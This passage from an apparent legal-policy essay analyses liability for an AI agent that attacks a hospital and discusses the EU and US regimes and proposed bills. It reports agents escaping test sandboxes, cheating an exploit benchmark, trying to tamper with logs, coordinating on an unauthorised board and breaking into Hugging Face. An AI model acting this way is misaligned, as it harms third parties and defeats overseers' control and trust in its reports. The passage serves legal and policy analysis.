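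This test can cover capability gains that fall outside the AI Act's one-third rule. A consultancy that gives B's finished agent a new scaffold and a library of exploits may have substantially modified the agent and become liable as its manufacturer. The directive also treats a substantially modified product as newly on the market, so an agent released in 2025 could come under the new rules after a major update in 2027.

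The directive's main gap is that only people can claim, not companies. It covers losses including injury and damage to personal property, but not damage to property used exclusively for work. The patient could therefore claim for her injury, but the hospital could not recover its $2 million. It would have to rely on contract or on national negligence law, which usually requires proving that a particular company was at fault.

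The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to one AI product.

### Three ways the same accident could happen

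The agent shut down the hospital's server in every version of the example, but who is liable depends partly on why it did so. The table assumes that the patient can prove the reason, that A and C supplied B in the ordinary way, and that American courts treat the software as a product.

| Cause of the accident | US component-parts rule | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the weights | A and B | A and B |
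| A defective scanner | C and B | C and B |
| Two sound parts that are dangerous together | B; also A or C if it substantially participated in the integration | B; probably not A or C |

If training has left A's model with a tendency to ignore the list of permitted addresses when a task gets difficult, the model itself is arguably defective, and so is the agent that B built on it. B could not have found the flaw by inspecting the weights, but a seller can be liable for a defective product without having been careless.

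It is hard to prove that the flaw is in the weights. Experts could run A's model in several other scaffolds and run other models in B's. If A's model fails to follow the list in every scaffold and the other models follow it, that is evidence that the flaw is in the weights. If the problem appears only when A's model runs in B's scaffold, it may come from the kind of interaction that made the CORE-Bench scores hard to explain. The court would then have to decide whether A's model is defective or B integrated it badly.

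A might also use the EU directive's exemption for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed that exemption. The defence will probably become harder to use as developers publish more cases of agents leaving their test environments.

In another version, the model follows its instructions, but a bug in C's scanner makes it report the hospital's machines as part of D's network. The component C sold is defective, and so is the agent B sold. A has a strong defence because its model was sound and it did not contribute to the bug, even though the model planned the whole attack. B could not defend itself by showing that the bug arrived in an update after the sale if it had authorised C to supply updates.

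If D itself connected the scanner to the agent, however, B can argue that the agent it sold was safe and that it never approved this tool. That argument is weaker if B advertised the agent as compatible with any scanner, because B was then inviting customers to connect one.

In the last version, the model and the scanner both work as intended, but B's design makes the combination dangerous. The scanner correctly lists every machine it can reach, including the hospital's, and does not label them as belonging to D. B's scaffold passes this list to the model under the heading "targets", and the model reasonably treats the heading as permission.

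Under the American rule, B is liable for the finished agent, and A and C are liable only if they substantially participated in the integration. The EU directive likewise exempts the maker of a component if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. But a claimant could argue that a model sold for use with tools should handle an ordinary list from a scanner, since a court must consider the foreseeable effect of connected products. If that argument succeeded, the model would be defective and the accident would belong in the first row of the table.

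Courts have sometimes gone further when a product's normal use creates the danger. In *Tellez-Cordova v. Campbell-Hausfeld* (2004), a California appeal court allowed a worker to sue the makers of grinding tools over toxic dust that came from the metal he was grinding. Using the tools as intended released the dust, so they were not simply harmless components. By analogy, a model sold specifically for breaking into networks is harder to defend as a general-purpose component than one that also does unrelated everyday tasks.

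Rewarding A for staying out of the integration could lead its lawyers to advise against helping B, even though A may know better than B how its model responds to misleading headings. The exception for technical advice reduces this problem, but A would still have to guess when its advice counts as participation.

### Sharing the cost

Suppose a court awards the patient $1 million and finds B 60% responsible, A 20% and D 20%. These percentages measure responsibility, unlike the similar-looking shares in the worked example, which measure contributions to the agent's success rate. SB 53's "materially contribute" test defines the risks that a developer must manage and does not determine these percentages.

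If liability is joint and several, the patient can collect the whole $1 million from any of the three. She might choose A because it has the most money. A could then seek $600,000 from B and $200,000 from D. If liability is only several, each pays its own share, so the patient loses $600,000 if B is bankrupt.

American states differ on which rule applies. In California, defendants are generally jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills but only severally liable for pain and suffering. The EU directive makes all the liable companies jointly and severally liable to the injured person. They can recover from one another, but a manufacturer may have agreed by contract not to recover from a small or very small company that supplied a software component. If B made such an agreement with C, B could bear the full cost of C's bug.

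A's terms of service might similarly require B to cover any damages A has to pay. Such a clause determines which company ends up paying, but it cannot take away the patient's claim, because she never agreed to it.

### When the customer intends the attack

If D had instead pointed the agent at the hospital deliberately, it would have committed a crime and would be liable for the damage. The patient might still sue A and B, especially if D had no money or nobody could find D.

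A traditional defence is that a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the chain of causation. American courts often reject this defence when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If B sold anonymous customers an agent that could attack any address, an attack was easy to foresee. If B checked who its customers were, required proof that they owned the network and watched for suspicious targets, it could more plausibly argue that it took reasonable care and that D deceived it.

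Under the EU directive, a third party's act that contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. But this matters only if the product was defective. The patient would have to show that people are entitled to expect safeguards against this kind of misuse, and that the agent lacked them. An agent with good but imperfect safeguards might not be defective, even if it caused the same injury.

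Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models when people misuse them. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks.

### Open weights and no contract

If company A publishes its model's weights and company B downloads them, the two may never have been in contact. B may have accepted a licence in which A disclaims all responsibility, which makes it hard for B to recover money from A.

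Product liability does not require the patient to have a contract with either company. She may have more difficulty finding out whose model it was. Before the accident, someone else may have removed the safety training from a copy of A's model, and B may have downloaded that copy from an anonymous account. If the dangerous tendency came from the modification, A can reply that the weights it released did not have that tendency. The patient could respond that removing the safety training was so easy and predictable that A was careless to rely on that training.

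The EU directive does not cover free and open-source software that its maker develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If B builds such software into a commercial product, B is liable for defects in it and the software's maker is not. This exemption clearly protects a volunteer who publishes a scanner. It is less clear how it applies to a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid service. Some open-weight licences are also too restrictive to count as open source.

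Two American drafts deal with modified weights differently. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the argument for company-based regulation discussed earlier, has drafted a statute under which a person who fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of the fine-tuned version. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has published a template product liability bill for US states. The bill would count abilities from a model's original design or later fine-tuning when determining whether it is a frontier model. This test doesn't mention tools or scaffolds, so B could use them to add a great deal of capability without affecting that part of the definition.

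### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most prominent legal case about an unauthorised attack by an AI agent arose from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in environments meant to be isolated. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that its AI escaped, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers.

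*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The agents were working on *ExploitGym*, the exploit-building test described earlier, and within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any of its tasks. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept cheated answers, including by attempting to tamper with logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

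About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face described the intrusion as an attempt to get answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

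In an extract quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, at least one agent refused to take part and described another agent's actions as malicious. If the agents ran on the same model, the refusal would make it harder to define a defect in the weights, because the alleged flaw would be a tendency that appears in only some runs.

For the investigation, three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the copy of METR's report published by beSpacific (2026), and OpenAI could redact what they wrote. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. One commenter on LessWrong objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms of access and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The lawsuit may establish more about the cause, because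 a court can order a company to hand over documents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

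The suit brings claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. For the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct endangers critical infrastructure and the public.

He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return any money it obtained improperly. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted only 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000 for the two defendants, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. Even so, the orders to change its practices may matter more than the penalties.

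OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

The problem appears to be widespread. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. This is a limited defense for OpenAI, because a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it, and the more such incidents a company knows about, the harder it is to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

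The case could establish whether a developer is responsible for what its agents do during internal tests, before it has sold anything. It may also show whether a court will consider an attack foreseeable when nobody told the agents to carry it out. Both answers would matter to A whenever it tests a new model with tools.

It cannot settle how A, B and C should share a loss, because OpenAI supplied both the models and the environment that failed to contain them. OpenAI was responsible for the cause whether it was a tendency in the weights or a badly isolated test network, so the component-parts rule is not in dispute. Bonta's two claims do not require a defective product. The EU directive wouldn't have applied, since the models were still experimental and Hugging Face is a company.

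In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing of the danger, although other people had applied the paint. A model developer that knowingly promoted its model for a dangerous use might face a similar argument over a system that someone else built.

Florida's earlier suit relies more directly on product liability. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state included claims for negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance. But OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so that case also does not involve separate suppliers.

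### Liability for the developer or the system provider

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that liability law for AI agents still has important gaps, especially for model developers. Several American proposals would fill these gaps by making developers liable more often.

The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its sponsors had published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs's complaint that companies' own models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

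The attack on Hugging Face would be a clear example of what this liability is for. In the hospital case, it would probably make A liable for the flaw in the weights. It might also make A liable when B's misleading heading caused the accident, since A's model took an action that nobody intended. B could reply that the scaffold executed every command, but a rule that accepted this distinction would cover almost no agents, because models only send requests. But if D had chosen the hospital as a target, the attack was intended, at least by D, and the rule might not apply. The final wording would have to specify whose intention counts.

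Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Another model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and make the developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm the model causes. The developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

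The bill would also void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability, according to a summary from the Future of Life Institute. A therefore could not use its terms of service to shift the cost back to B.

The best reason to make A liable is that it can fix a flaw in the model once, for every product that uses it, while B and thousands of other providers can only work around the flaw. A also has more money than most of its customers. If B owes $50 million but has $1 million, the patient and the hospital can collect at most $1 million between them, and B had little financial reason to prevent losses above that amount.

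A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI on California's earlier bill, SB 1047, argues that a company judged only on whether it followed its safety plan may concentrate on proving that it did, whereas strict liability forces it to ask what would make its systems safe. The commentary considers lost innovation the strongest objection to strict liability, but replies that developers would pay only for the harm they cause, which they could afford if their systems do more good than harm.

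Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm but receive only part of the benefit, since much of it goes to customers and the public. The developer might therefore withhold a model that does more good than harm. Strict liability also deters less once the possible damage exceeds everything the developer owns, which could easily happen in a catastrophe.

The argument for making B, which built the agent, liable is that B chooses the tools, writes the instructions and decides whether the agent must ask before it enters a new network. B can also test the finished agent, whereas A, which supplied the model, cannot test the model in thousands of products that don't exist yet. If A had to pay for every mistake by its customers, it might refuse to supply small companies or charge them far more. The same reasoning supports the component-parts rule.

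The two arguments apply to different accidents. It makes more sense to hold B liable when its design made two sound parts dangerous, and to hold A liable when the model behaves badly in many scaffolds, because B could not have fixed the weights. The patient will rarely know which of these happened, and the companies have the logs and weights that she lacks, so it seems fairer to let her recover from either company and leave the two of them to argue about the cause.

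A bill before the Illinois General Assembly would instead limit developers' liability. Its definition of a developer is close to SB 53's, except that a model can also count as frontier if its computing power cost more than $100 million. A could qualify for the bill's protection, but B would not. If A were protected, the patient would have to seek compensation from B and D.
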